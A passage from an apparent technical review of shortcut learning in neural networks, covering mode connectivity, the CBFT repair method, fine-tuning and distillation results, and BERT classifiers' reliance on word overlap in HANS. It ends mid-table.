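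Proving the conjecture from there would also require showing that networks with the same features have the same activation patterns. This can fail even in a network with two units. Suppose all training inputs are positive and the correct output equals the input. The network outputs (x + x)/2 = x with weights of 1 and 1, and (2x + 0)/2 = x with weights of 2 and −1. Gradient descent can reach either solution, because a unit that starts with a negative weight is never active on these inputs, so its weight never changes.

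Halfway between the two solutions, the weights are 1.5 and 0 and the output is 0.75x, which is wrong. Swapping the units gives the same result. So a barrier separates the two networks even though they agree on every positive input. The conjecture can't hold for every network that gradient descent produces, although it might still hold for most large ones.

Lubana and colleagues measure how much two networks' activation patterns differ by comparing the share of active units in each, which they describe as a Wasserstein-1 distance. They treat a distance of zero as a guarantee that a straight path exists, but networks with equal shares can still have different activation patterns. Suppose each network has two units. In one network, the same unit is active for two pictures, while in the other, a different unit is active for each. Half of each network's units are active for each picture, so the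 distance is zero, but no single reordering of the units aligns the networks on both pictures.

### The experiment with attributes of complexity 0 and 4

To test the theory, Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden units on 50,000 artificial inputs, each a list of 128 numbers. Some networks could use only the K = 0 attribute, some only the K = 4 attribute, and some both. Networks that could use both used only the simple one, as the earlier test of simplicity bias had shown. They examined the straight paths on 10,000 inputs in which both attributes predicted the label.

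| First network trained with | Second network trained with | Attributes they use | Straight low-loss path |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0 only | both | the same | Yes, without reordering |
| K = 4 only | K = 4 only, different seed | the same | Yes, after reordering |
| K = 4 only | K = 0 only, or both | different | No, even after reordering |

The last row agrees with Theorem 1. The other two rows support the conjecture, because networks that used the same attribute had a straight path between them. The K = 4 pair is the stronger test, since these networks had a barrier until reordering removed it. The networks that used the simple attribute needed no reordering because all their units were always active.

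This experiment includes two separate runs that learn the same feature, a control missing from the first experiment on photographs. However, it covers only a few pairs of networks with one hidden layer, and reordering works best in wide, shallow networks. Lubana and colleagues also cite Juneja and colleagues, who found that text classifiers without a straight path between them generalised differently.

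### A straight path between networks with different features

A straight path doesn't prove that two networks share their features. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a linear model, y = Wx, in which a straight path of zero loss connects any two solutions.

Suppose that a bird picture has a shape s and a background b, each equal to 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. In the training pictures, s and b always match. A linear model computes w₁s + w₂b. One model uses only the shape, with weights (1, 0), and the other uses only the background, with weights (0, 1). On the straight path between them, the output is

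(1 − t)s + tb

which equals s on every training picture, so the loss is zero all the way. If an experimenter randomises the background, s and b conflict in half of the pictures. On those, the output is (1 − 2t)s, which has the correct sign only while t is below 0.5. Accuracy on the altered pictures is 100% in the first half of the path and 50% in the second, although nothing changes on the original pictures.

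Lubana and colleagues consider this exception mainly theoretical. They argue that if several attributes are equally simple, gradient training learns to use all of them, so there is no need to create a second network that uses a different one. In the bird example, this would give weights of (0.5, 0.5). But a model trained on pictures with random backgrounds would still learn (1, 0). A straight path with zero loss on the original pictures connects these two models, and only the first depends on the background. The exception therefore still applies, at least when the two networks have different training data, as they do in a test with planted cues.

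No one has an exact measure of the complexity of a shape or a background, so it is hard to say whether two features in real photographs are similar enough in complexity for this to happen.

### Different answers inside one low-loss region

Networks with a straight path between them can also give different answers. Yunis and colleagues studied this in work first published in 2022. They trained a network for a short time, made several copies and finished training each with the training examples in a different order. They then mixed the weights of all the copies in random proportions, rather than mixing two copies at a time.

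If the copies separated early in training, but not too early, the mixtures almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy. Random changes to a copy's parameters almost always made it worse. The distances between the copies were of the same order as the distances the parameters had moved during training, so the copies were not close together.

Yunis then counted the training examples that every copy in such a group classified correctly. Unless the copies fitted the training data perfectly, this number was well below the number that a typical copy classified correctly. The number that every copy across several groups classified correctly was even lower. Yunis concludes that the copies in a group do not compute similar functions and that being able to mix their parameters is only loosely related to giving the same answers.

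But the count exaggerates the disagreement because it requires all copies to be right at once. If ten networks are each 90% accurate and err independently, all ten are right on only about 35% of the examples. Comparing two copies at a time would be easier to interpret. The result does show that finding a straight path between copies can't replace comparing their answers. It leaves open whether the copies use the same features, since networks that do can still make different errors.

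In later experiments, Yunis found a closer link between straight paths and the weights. Each layer's table of weights amplifies some directions in its input more than others. Copies with a straight path between them shared a few of the most amplified directions. Networks without a common early phase of training had neither, even when they had processed the later examples in the same order. This suggests that a straight path reflects a shared training history. Networks with a shared history may well have learned the same features, but one can't tell from the shared directions which attributes of a picture those features are.

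### Symmetries that depend on the data

The conjecture allows for symmetries such as reordering, but recent work shows that other symmetries may also matter. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives new theoretical cases in which straight paths fail and conditions under which they approximately exist. Bürgin and colleagues study changes to the parameters that preserve a layer's output only on the inputs it receives. For example, a unit with no connection to one pixel may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels that vary with it. Units with different connections can then swap roles on real pictures, even though the swap would change the function on arbitrary inputs.

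This makes a barrier weaker evidence of different features, because an experimenter who has tried every reordering may still have missed a change that would align the networks on the data. Bürgin and colleagues also examine designs that fix some weights in advance, so that each unit tends to take the same role in every training run. Experimenters can sometimes mix such networks without reordering their units. This does not always work, because units that are formally different may still be interchangeable on the data.

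In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) construct large regions of parameter space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. Every straight path inside such a region preserves the outputs to the same degree, which is a stronger condition than low loss. In preliminary experiments, networks that shared an early phase of training also shared many of the directions in which their parameters could move without changing the outputs.

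These regions still depend on the dataset used to construct them. If every picture in the dataset has a box in the matching position, constant outputs on those pictures do not show whether the outputs would stay constant if the box moved. In networks trained on handwritten digits, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that 96.7 to 99.4% of the directions in the hidden layers remained valid after they added photographs of house numbers to the dataset. They did not test a planted cue, but an experimenter could do so by including the cue-randomised and image-replaced pictures when constructing the region.

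## Does fine-tuning on clean data remove a cue?

A developer who finds that a network relies on a cue can fine-tune it on pictures without the cue. Fine-tuning on these clean pictures rewards the network for recognising objects, but doesn't penalise it for following the box, because the pictures never show a box in the wrong position. Lubana and colleagues compared several ways of repairing networks with clean pictures and scored the repaired networks on the four test sets.

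### The repair benchmark

The benchmark starts with a ResNet-18 trained on 47,500 pictures, of which 60, 70, 80 or 90% carry a cue. Each repair method then trains the network further on another 2,500 pictures without a cue. The two sets share no pictures, so the network never sees the same picture with and without a cue. All scores are averages over three seeds.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains every parameter. Lubana and colleagues used initial learning rates of 0.01 (medium) and 0.001 (small). They left out results for a large rate, which often gave poor accuracy on clean pictures.

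Last-layer retraining, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues, changes only the final layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each class. The method assumes that the earlier layers already detect the object and that the final layer just gives the cue too much weight. Lubana and colleagues applied it by giving the final layer new random weights and training it for 100 passes through the clean pictures.

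Linear probing followed by fine-tuning begins the same way, then trains the whole network for 20 more passes. Kumar and colleagues proposed it because fine-tuning can distort useful features the network has already learned. Lubana and colleagues tried three learning rates for the second stage and reported the best result.

### Good accuracy on clean pictures can hide reliance on the cue

The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks originally trained on pictures, 70% of which had a cue. Ordinary fine-tuning used the medium learning rate.

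| Dataset | Repair method | Cue-removed | Cue-kept | Cue-randomised | Image-replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last-layer retraining | 70.9 | 95.8 | 29.9 | 65.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 69.6 | 87.3 | 18.7 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last-layer retraining | 31.5 | 98.6 | 11.3 | 89.6 |
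| CIFAR-100 | Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 31.1 | 90.2 | 9.89 | 78.5 |
| Dominoes | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.6 | 96.6 | 42.7 | 58.7 |
| Dominoes | Last-layer retraining | 73.9 | 93.2 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Dominoes | Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 72.7 | 88.0 | 34.8 | 50.9 |

These networks all still rely on the cue after fine-tuning. A randomised cue removes 44 to 73% of the accuracy they have on pictures without a cue. When another photograph replaces the original but the cue stays, they give the cue's class 51 to 90% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, or 1% on CIFAR-100. A developer who tested them only on pictures without a cue might consider the repair a success, because they are far more accurate there than networks trained only on the 2,500 clean pictures.

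The pattern holds throughout the benchmark. The competing methods produced 48 sets of scores across the three datasets and four cue shares, counting both learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning. In every set, accuracy was at least 9.8 points lower with a randomised cue than without a cue. The image-replaced score was at least 26.6% on the ten-class datasets and at least 19.6% on CIFAR-100.

Retraining only the final layer on clean data does not remove the cue. The new layer starts from random weights and is trained on pictures without boxes, yet the network still gives the box's class for most image-replaced pictures. The earlier layers must therefore respond to a box much as they respond to the object it stands for, so training the final layer to classify photographs of planes as "plane" also makes it classify the plane's box as "plane". This agrees with *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts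 in Deep Networks* (2025), which found that shortcut learning in vision models is not confined to any single layer. Earlier parts of the networks mostly helped to encode the shortcut, and later parts lost information about the intended features.

Comparing only the cue-removed and cue-kept scores can also hide a network's reliance on the cue. On CIFAR-10 with 80% cue data, the network repaired by linear probing and fine-tuning scored 64.4% without a box and 63.8% with a matching one, but 18.8% with a randomised box and 48.0% with the image replaced. So when box and photograph conflict, it predicts the box's class about 46% of the time and the photograph's class about 14%. The first two scores are presumably close because a matching box corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong.

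On CIFAR-10, a larger share of cue data made the cue easier to remove. With the medium learning rate, the image-replaced score after fine-tuning was 83.4% at a 60% share and 46.6% at a 90% share. This is probably because networks trained with more cues had learned less about the photographs, so clean photographs produced larger errors and fine-tuning changed the parameters more. With the small learning rate, the score stayed between 90 and 91% at every share.

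### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different features if there is a loss barrier on the straight path between their parameters. Their method, CBFT, therefore moves a network's parameters away from the original ones until a loss barrier separates them. It also trains the network to respond to pictures with a cue as it does to clean ones.

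Let θ_C be the original parameters, which stay fixed, and θ the parameters being trained. D_C is the original training data, D_NC is the clean data, and L is the average loss, as before. With K classes, CBFT minimises

L_clean + L_barrier + L_inv / K

The clean-data loss is the same one that ordinary fine-tuning uses, and it keeps the network accurate on pictures without a cue:

L_clean = L(θ; D_NC)

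The barrier loss mixes the new parameters with the original ones and measures the loss of the resulting network on the original training data:

L_barrier = average over t of |λ − L((1 − t)θ + tθ_C; D_C)|

It is smallest when the mixed networks have a loss of λ, which Lubana and colleagues set to 1. At that loss, a network gives the correct label a probability of about 37%. Without this target, training could keep increasing the loss on the path indefinitely. Lubana and colleagues draw t from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and cut off at 0 and 1, to put the barrier near the middle of the path.

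The invariance loss compares the network's internal response to the two datasets:

L_inv = Σ ‖r̄ₖ(D_C) − r̄ₖ(D_NC)‖², summed over the classes k

Here r̄ₖ(D) is the average output of the next-to-last layer for pictures of class k in dataset D. If the network responds strongly to the box for planes, its average response to planes will differ between the two datasets, and the loss pushes the averages together. The method compares averages, so it doesn't need the same photograph with and without a box.

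The comparison with the other methods is uneven because CBFT's barrier and invariance losses both use the original training pictures, including their cues, while the other methods train only on the 2,500 clean pictures. Some of CBFT's advantage may therefore come from the additional data.

### How well it works

The next table gives CBFT's accuracies at the lowest and highest shares of cue data.

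| Dataset | Cue share | Cue-removed | Cue-kept | Cue-randomised | Image-replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |
| Dominoes | 60% | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 |
| Dominoes | 90% | 67.2 | 68.7 | 61.5 | 14.9 |

On CIFAR-10, CBFT nearly removes the network's reliance on the box. Even at a 90% share, a matching box raises accuracy by only 4.6 points, and a randomised box leaves it unchanged. CBFT lowers accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, and at the 90% share it has the highest cue-removed score of all the methods.

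On CIFAR-100, networks repaired with CBFT still rely on the cue, although Lubana and colleagues write that the repaired networks are "completely invariant" to the presence of cues. At a 90% share, a matching box raises accuracy from 28.5% to 72.9%, and the network gives the box's class for 46.0% of image-replaced pictures. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning lowers that second figure to 19.6%, but the resulting network is right only 28.6% of the time when the box matches. Some reliance remains after CBFT even at a 60% share, where a matching box adds 22 points to accuracy.

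On Dominoes, the remaining reliance is smaller but still visible. At a 70% share, CBFT scores 70.0% with matching clothing and 59.2% with random clothing.

These 2023 results come from one small network design and 32-by-32-pixel images. They show that a fine-tuned network can be accurate on clean data and still rely on the cue, but they don't establish how often fine-tuning fails on larger networks or with natural cues.

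### A low score with the wrong cause

Lubana and colleagues also ran CBFT without the barrier loss and without the invariance loss. The table shows the results at an 80% share of cue data, with ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate for comparison.

| Dataset | Method | Cue-removed | Cue-kept | Cue-randomised | Image-replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
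| CIFAR-10 | Full CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Without barrier loss | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Without invariance loss | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.6 | 99.0 | 11.4 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full CBFT | 34.6 | 69.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Without barrier loss | 34.6 | 99.9 | 11.3 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Without invariance loss | 34.1 | 70.2 | 23.5 | 36.7 |
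| Dominoes | Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.1 | 95.7 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Dominoes | Full CBFT | 70.8 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 11.9 |
| Dominoes | Without barrier loss | 74.5 | 93.3 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
| Dominoes | Without invariance loss | 71.3 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 6.92 |

Of the Dominoes networks, the one trained without the invariance loss has the best image-replaced score, 6.92%, but its cue-kept score shows that the clothing affects its predictions. It recognises 71.3% of the objects without clothing, but only 20.1% when matching clothing appears beside them.

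Lubana and colleagues explain that a network can create a barrier by learning to avoid the class the cue indicates. The formula makes this easy because, when t is close to 0, the mixed network is almost the same as the new network, so the new network can lower the barrier loss by making errors on the original training pictures. The invariance loss counteracts this by keeping the new network's responses to those pictures close to its responses to clean ones.

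If the experimenters drew the clothing and photographs in Dominoes at random from all ten classes, the scores imply that the network chose the clothing's class for about 5.5% of the conflicting pictures, compared with 8.6% if its errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes. The network thus avoids the clothing's class somewhat, but mostly it fails whenever clothing is present, whether or not the clothing matches the photograph.

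How much the barrier loss helps also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, removing it leaves the network as reliant on the box as ordinary fine-tuning does. On CIFAR-10, the version without it scores 66.3% with a randomised box, compared with 37.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, so much of the improvement doesn't require a barrier. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak support for the conjecture about straight paths, although Lubana and colleagues treat CBFT's success as further evidence for it.

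### Pictures that contradict the cue

Kirichenko and colleagues designed last-layer retraining for balanced data, in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. With the bird pictures, this would mean as many waterbirds on land as on water. The background then contradicts the label in half of the pictures, so a final layer that uses the background makes errors, which retraining can correct. Pictures without any cue don't cause these errors, so they don't correct the layer's use of the cue.

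Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested how much the balance matters. They used ResNet-50s for bird pictures and for photographs of faces, where the label was hair colour and the cue was gender, and the language model BERT for two text datasets. In both the original training and the retraining, they varied the number of examples in the rare combinations from 5% to 100% of the number in the common ones, keeping the total amount of data the same.

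Last-layer retraining clearly improved accuracy on the worst combination only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. The resulting accuracy closely followed that of networks trained from the start on data with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 for the bird pictures and for a collection of online comments.

Lubana and colleagues' benchmark therefore does not test last-layer retraining under the conditions that method was designed for. It does not include retraining on 2,500 pictures with boxes in random positions, a comparison that is easy to make with a planted cue. If that retraining removed the reliance on the cue, the failures in the benchmark would come from the choice of data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

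*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that a pretrained model's biases can persist after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data do not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited biases but could correct them with relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data, often with little loss of performance. In *SWiFT* (2025), however, fine-tuning whole networks on balanced data gave inconsistent results. Retraining only the last layer sometimes gave poor accuracy, which the study attributes to features that had not captured the task well enough.

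If the fine-tuning data still contain the cue in its usual place, nothing in training pushes the network to stop using it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied one component of an image model that concentrated on text stamped in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. After they fine-tuned the whole model on X-rays, the component still concentrated on the text in 121 of the 123. These counts measure where the component concentrates, not what determines the diagnosis. When they disabled the component in two classifiers, predictions changed for only 5% and 0.5% of the X-rays, and no more often where it had concentrated on the text. They suggest that other components carry the same information, but the result would be the same if the classifiers made little use of the text.

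### Repair without counterexamples

Sometimes the labelled data contain no counterexamples to a cue. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image model, on 2,066 bird pictures in which every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. They then tested it on new birds, each shown once on each background. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

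They then used 128 unlabelled pictures, 64 birds each shown on both backgrounds, to find the direction in which the model's internal representation moved when only the background changed. During training, a penalty discouraged the output from depending on that direction. Applying the penalty at the last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured the dependence. The method resembles CBFT's invariance loss, but its paired pictures isolate the effect of the background, whereas CBFT's class averages over different photographs only approximate it.

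When Fel and colleagues kept the direction fixed during training, the model began to encode the background along another direction, which the penalty did not cover, so they recalculated the penalized direction every 100 training steps. They measured accuracy on birds with exchanged backgrounds, so the improvement reflects a change in behaviour and not just a lower penalty.

Other penalties act on explanation maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly influenced a prediction. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested such penalties with three planted cues: a coloured square, a matching background and a colour cast over the whole picture. The penalties increased the share of marked importance that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that altered the training pictures instead, for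 example by showing only the object, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A convincing explanation map therefore can't replace testing a repaired network on pictures with randomised cues.

### Distilled and compressed networks

When the cue was right 90% of the time, Abbasi's small traffic classifiers, distilled or not, relied on it about twice as much as the large teacher did. The pattern was the same at 50% reliability, where a wrong cue lowered the teacher's score by 0.037, the distilled student's by 0.068 and the other student's by 0.069. All three relied heavily on a perfectly reliable cue, with losses of 0.800, 0.870 and 0.945.

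Abbasi also distilled students that never received the cue as an input. Students of teachers trained with a reliable cue were slightly more overconfident than students of teachers trained without one, with calibration errors 0.0086 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Their accuracy did not differ. Abbasi fixed the hypotheses before seeing the test results, which makes this small effect more credible.

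Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about size using images and text. They tested eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, using five network sizes and four datasets. On average, the scores of teachers and their students differed by 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 points on data where the shortcut failed. But students trained with and without a teacher differed by only 0.7 points where the shortcut failed. Training both teacher and student on better data, with balanced groups for images, reduced the teacher-student gaps to 2.3 and 5.4 points.

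The data used for distillation can itself introduce a cue. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) tested students whose training pictures contained planted cues. Students trained with simple distillation methods performed nearly at random on test pictures, while those trained with a method that aligned them more closely with the teacher's way of solving the task still performed well. However, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation disproportionately passes on a teacher's errors, and more so as the student depends more on the teacher's outputs.

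Compression can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtracted a language model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, split the difference into components and kept only the strongest. They tested three models on four classification tasks. On online comments, compression reduced the performance gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The method compresses only the change made by fine-tuning, so it can remove a shortcut learned at that stage but not one the original model already had.

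## Text classifiers that differ only in random seed

Lubana and colleagues produced networks that rely on different features by changing the training data or method, but text classifiers can diverge without either change. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 classifiers on the same sentences, with starting weights identical except in the last layer. Their accuracies all lay between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but ranged from 5% to 55% on sentences where a simple shortcut gives the wrong answer.

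### Entailment and word overlap

The classifiers perform natural language inference, the task of deciding what one sentence (the premise) implies about another (the hypothesis). If the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", the correct label is "entailment", because the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The other labels are "contradiction", for a hypothesis that the premise rules out, and "neutral", for one that the premise neither implies nor rules out.

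In this example, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a classifier could answer correctly using the lexical-overlap shortcut, which is to predict "entailment" whenever the words match. The shortcut fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but reverses who paid whom.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference*, counted how often this shortcut works in MNLI, a standard collection with 392,702 training pairs. Complete overlap occurs in 2,419 pairs, and the shortcut is right for 2,158 of them, or 89%. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could keep the shortcut and learn a second crude rule for these 133 pairs. Even if it got all 261 wrong, it would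 lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so an ordinary test can hardly detect the shortcut.

The same researchers built HANS, a diagnostic set for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it.

| Shortcut | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
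| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

For each of three shortcuts, HANS has five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 sentence pairs, for a total of 30,000. HANS has only two labels, so "contradiction" and "neutral" both count as "not entailment", and random guessing scores 50%. The four classifiers in the original study almost always answered "entailment". On pairs where that was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%.

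A similar set exists for paraphrase detection, where a classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training data are Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions. Only about 1,000 of these pairs consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) made harder pairs by swapping words within a question, for example turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" A language model filtered out unnatural sentences, and five people judged whether each remaining pair had the same meaning. The resulting set, PAWS-QQP, has 12,665 pairs, 31.3% of them paraphrases. A classifier with over 90% accuracy on QQP scored 33% on PAWS-QQP, about what it would get by always answering "paraphrase".

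### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large collection of text. Developers turn it into a classifier by adding a final layer and fine-tuning the whole network on labelled examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen did this 100 times with MNLI, changing only the final layer's random starting weights and the order of the training pairs. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent.

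| Test pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, overlap shortcut right | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, overlap shortcut wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| HANS, subsequence shortcut wrong | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS, constituent shortcut wrong | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The copies also gave similar answers to individual MNLI pairs. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of the pairs, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on another 526. On the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, the accuracies of the best and worst copies differ by 50 points, so those two copies must disagree on at least half of these pairs.

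The spread was large even for simple sentences. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across copies. On passive sentences, by contrast, no copy scored above 4%.

A developer who trained only one copy could therefore conclude almost anything about how strongly BERT relies on word overlap. If the standard deviation is 12 points, showing that two training methods are equivalent within 5 points takes about 98 runs per method, according to Knopov and Shvai's formula.

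### The convexity gap

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether one can tell from the weights of these copies which ones rely on overlap. For every pair of copies, they measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They then compared the five copies that scored best on the overlap cases with the five that scored worst. The loss stayed low along paths within each group but rose partway along paths between the groups.

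To compare all the copies, they introduced the convexity gap, the height of the highest loss barrier on any part of the straight path γ(t). If BH is the height of the barrier between two points on the path, then

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over s and t of BH(γ(s), γ(t))

Suppose the loss is 0.45 at both ends of the path, falls to 0.40 a quarter of the way along, rises to 0.44 in the middle and falls to 0.40 at three quarters. The path as a whole has no barrier, because the loss never exceeds 0.45. But the loss rises by 0.04 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.04.

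Juneja and colleagues treated the convexity gap as a distance between copies and applied spectral clustering, which represents the copies as points, places those with small gaps close together, and then divides the points into groups. They found two clusters, the smaller with 12 copies. They repeated the procedure with 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on QQP and again found two clusters.

The next table gives each cluster's mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of paraphrases a classifier finds with the share of its "paraphrase" answers that are right.

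| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS accuracy, overlap shortcut wrong | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |

Every copy in the smaller MNLI cluster relied heavily on overlap, but copies in the larger cluster varied in how much they relied on it. The means and standard deviations imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS scores. Scores also varied with position within the larger cluster, where copies near the border with the smaller cluster scored more like the copies in it.

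On PAWS-QQP, the difference between the clusters is consistent but tiny. If about three in ten pairs are paraphrases, always answering "paraphrase" gives an F1 of about 0.46, so neither cluster did well.

### What the clusters predict

The two MNLI clusters appear to rely on different shortcuts. Copies that did well on pairs contradicting the constituent shortcut tended to be in the smaller cluster, which did badly on pairs contradicting the overlap shortcut. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster recognises grammatical units but relies on them too much, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. Testing only the constituent shortcut would therefore rank the clusters in the opposite order from testing only overlap.

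The clusters predicted reliance on the subsequence shortcut poorly, although copies that did badly on it tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues argue from this that classifiers in the two clusters don't differ in whether they use word position, since a classifier needs word order to recognise a subsequence.

Juneja and colleagues' results support Lubana and colleagues' conjecture about straight paths and avoid two problems of the experiments with boxes. All the copies had the same training data. They also started from the same pretrained weights, so their units were probably already in matching order. Juneja and colleagues checked the order with an alignment method, which left it unchanged.

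However, the clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy, so general quality could explain part of the result. The MNLI gap is only 0.5 points, but that is 2.5 times the larger cluster's standard deviation, compared with 1.9 times for the HANS gap. Juneja and colleagues reply that the smaller cluster's best HANS score is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean, compared with 1.0 for its best MNLI score. They also point out that copies with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse on the constituent cases, which general quality would not explain.

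For the paraphrase classifiers, they concede that word overlap may not be the main difference between the clusters, because ordinary performance tracked the convexity gap better than performance on PAWS-QQP did. They measured ordinary performance and the convexity gap on the same validation data, which may have strengthened the link between the two.

The clusters did not appear for every model. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on the overlap cases. Its copies had convexity gaps of similar size but formed no clear clusters. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT by linear probing followed by fine-tuning, the gaps shrank and the clusters largely disappeared. A large convexity gap is therefore a reason to test whether two classifiers use different shortcuts, but it does not identify the shortcut or show that one exists.

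### Other causes of a low score

HANS pairs whose labels agree with the overlap shortcut are like pictures with the box in the matching position, and pairs whose labels contradict it are like pictures whose box and photograph conflict. But the image test uses the same photographs in both cases, while HANS uses sentences from different templates, so a classifier may do worse on one group because its sentences are harder or less familiar. HANS also has no equivalent of the cue-removed set, because every hypothesis repeats the words of its premise.

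McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote new sentences because editing existing ones can make them absurd. Swapping the nouns in "The student read the book" gives "The book read the student", which a classifier could reject without looking at the premise. In an earlier study they cite, Naik and colleagues edited existing pairs by adding "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses. This lowers the word overlap with the premise without changing the correct label, so it is closer to removing a box from a photograph, although the odd phrase may confuse a classifier.

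To check whether HANS was too hard, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen gave some of the pairs to people. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, and 95 online workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for online workers on MNLI in another study. HANS is therefore harder than MNLI. But the online workers scored about the same on HANS pairs whose answer was "entailment" (75%) as on the other pairs (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why the classifiers failed almost only on the non-entailment pairs.

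Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data brought most of the classifiers to high accuracy on HANS. They could therefore make the distinctions, although they may have memorised the templates. One experiment left out passive sentences labelled "entailment" but kept those labelled "not entailment". BERT then scored 0% on the missing kind, which suggests it had learned a new shortcut, answering "not entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

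### The HEUR score

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, score the pairs that agree with the shortcut (consistent) separately from those that contradict it (inconsistent). They summarise a classifier's reliance on the shortcut in one number:

HEUR = accuracy on consistent pairs − accuracy on inconsistent pairs

A classifier that always follows the shortcut scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its HEUR is 100. One that always answers correctly has a HEUR of 0. The table shows results on the overlap part of HANS, each the median of six runs.

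| Classifier | Passes through the training data | MNLI accuracy | Consistent | Inconsistent | HEUR |
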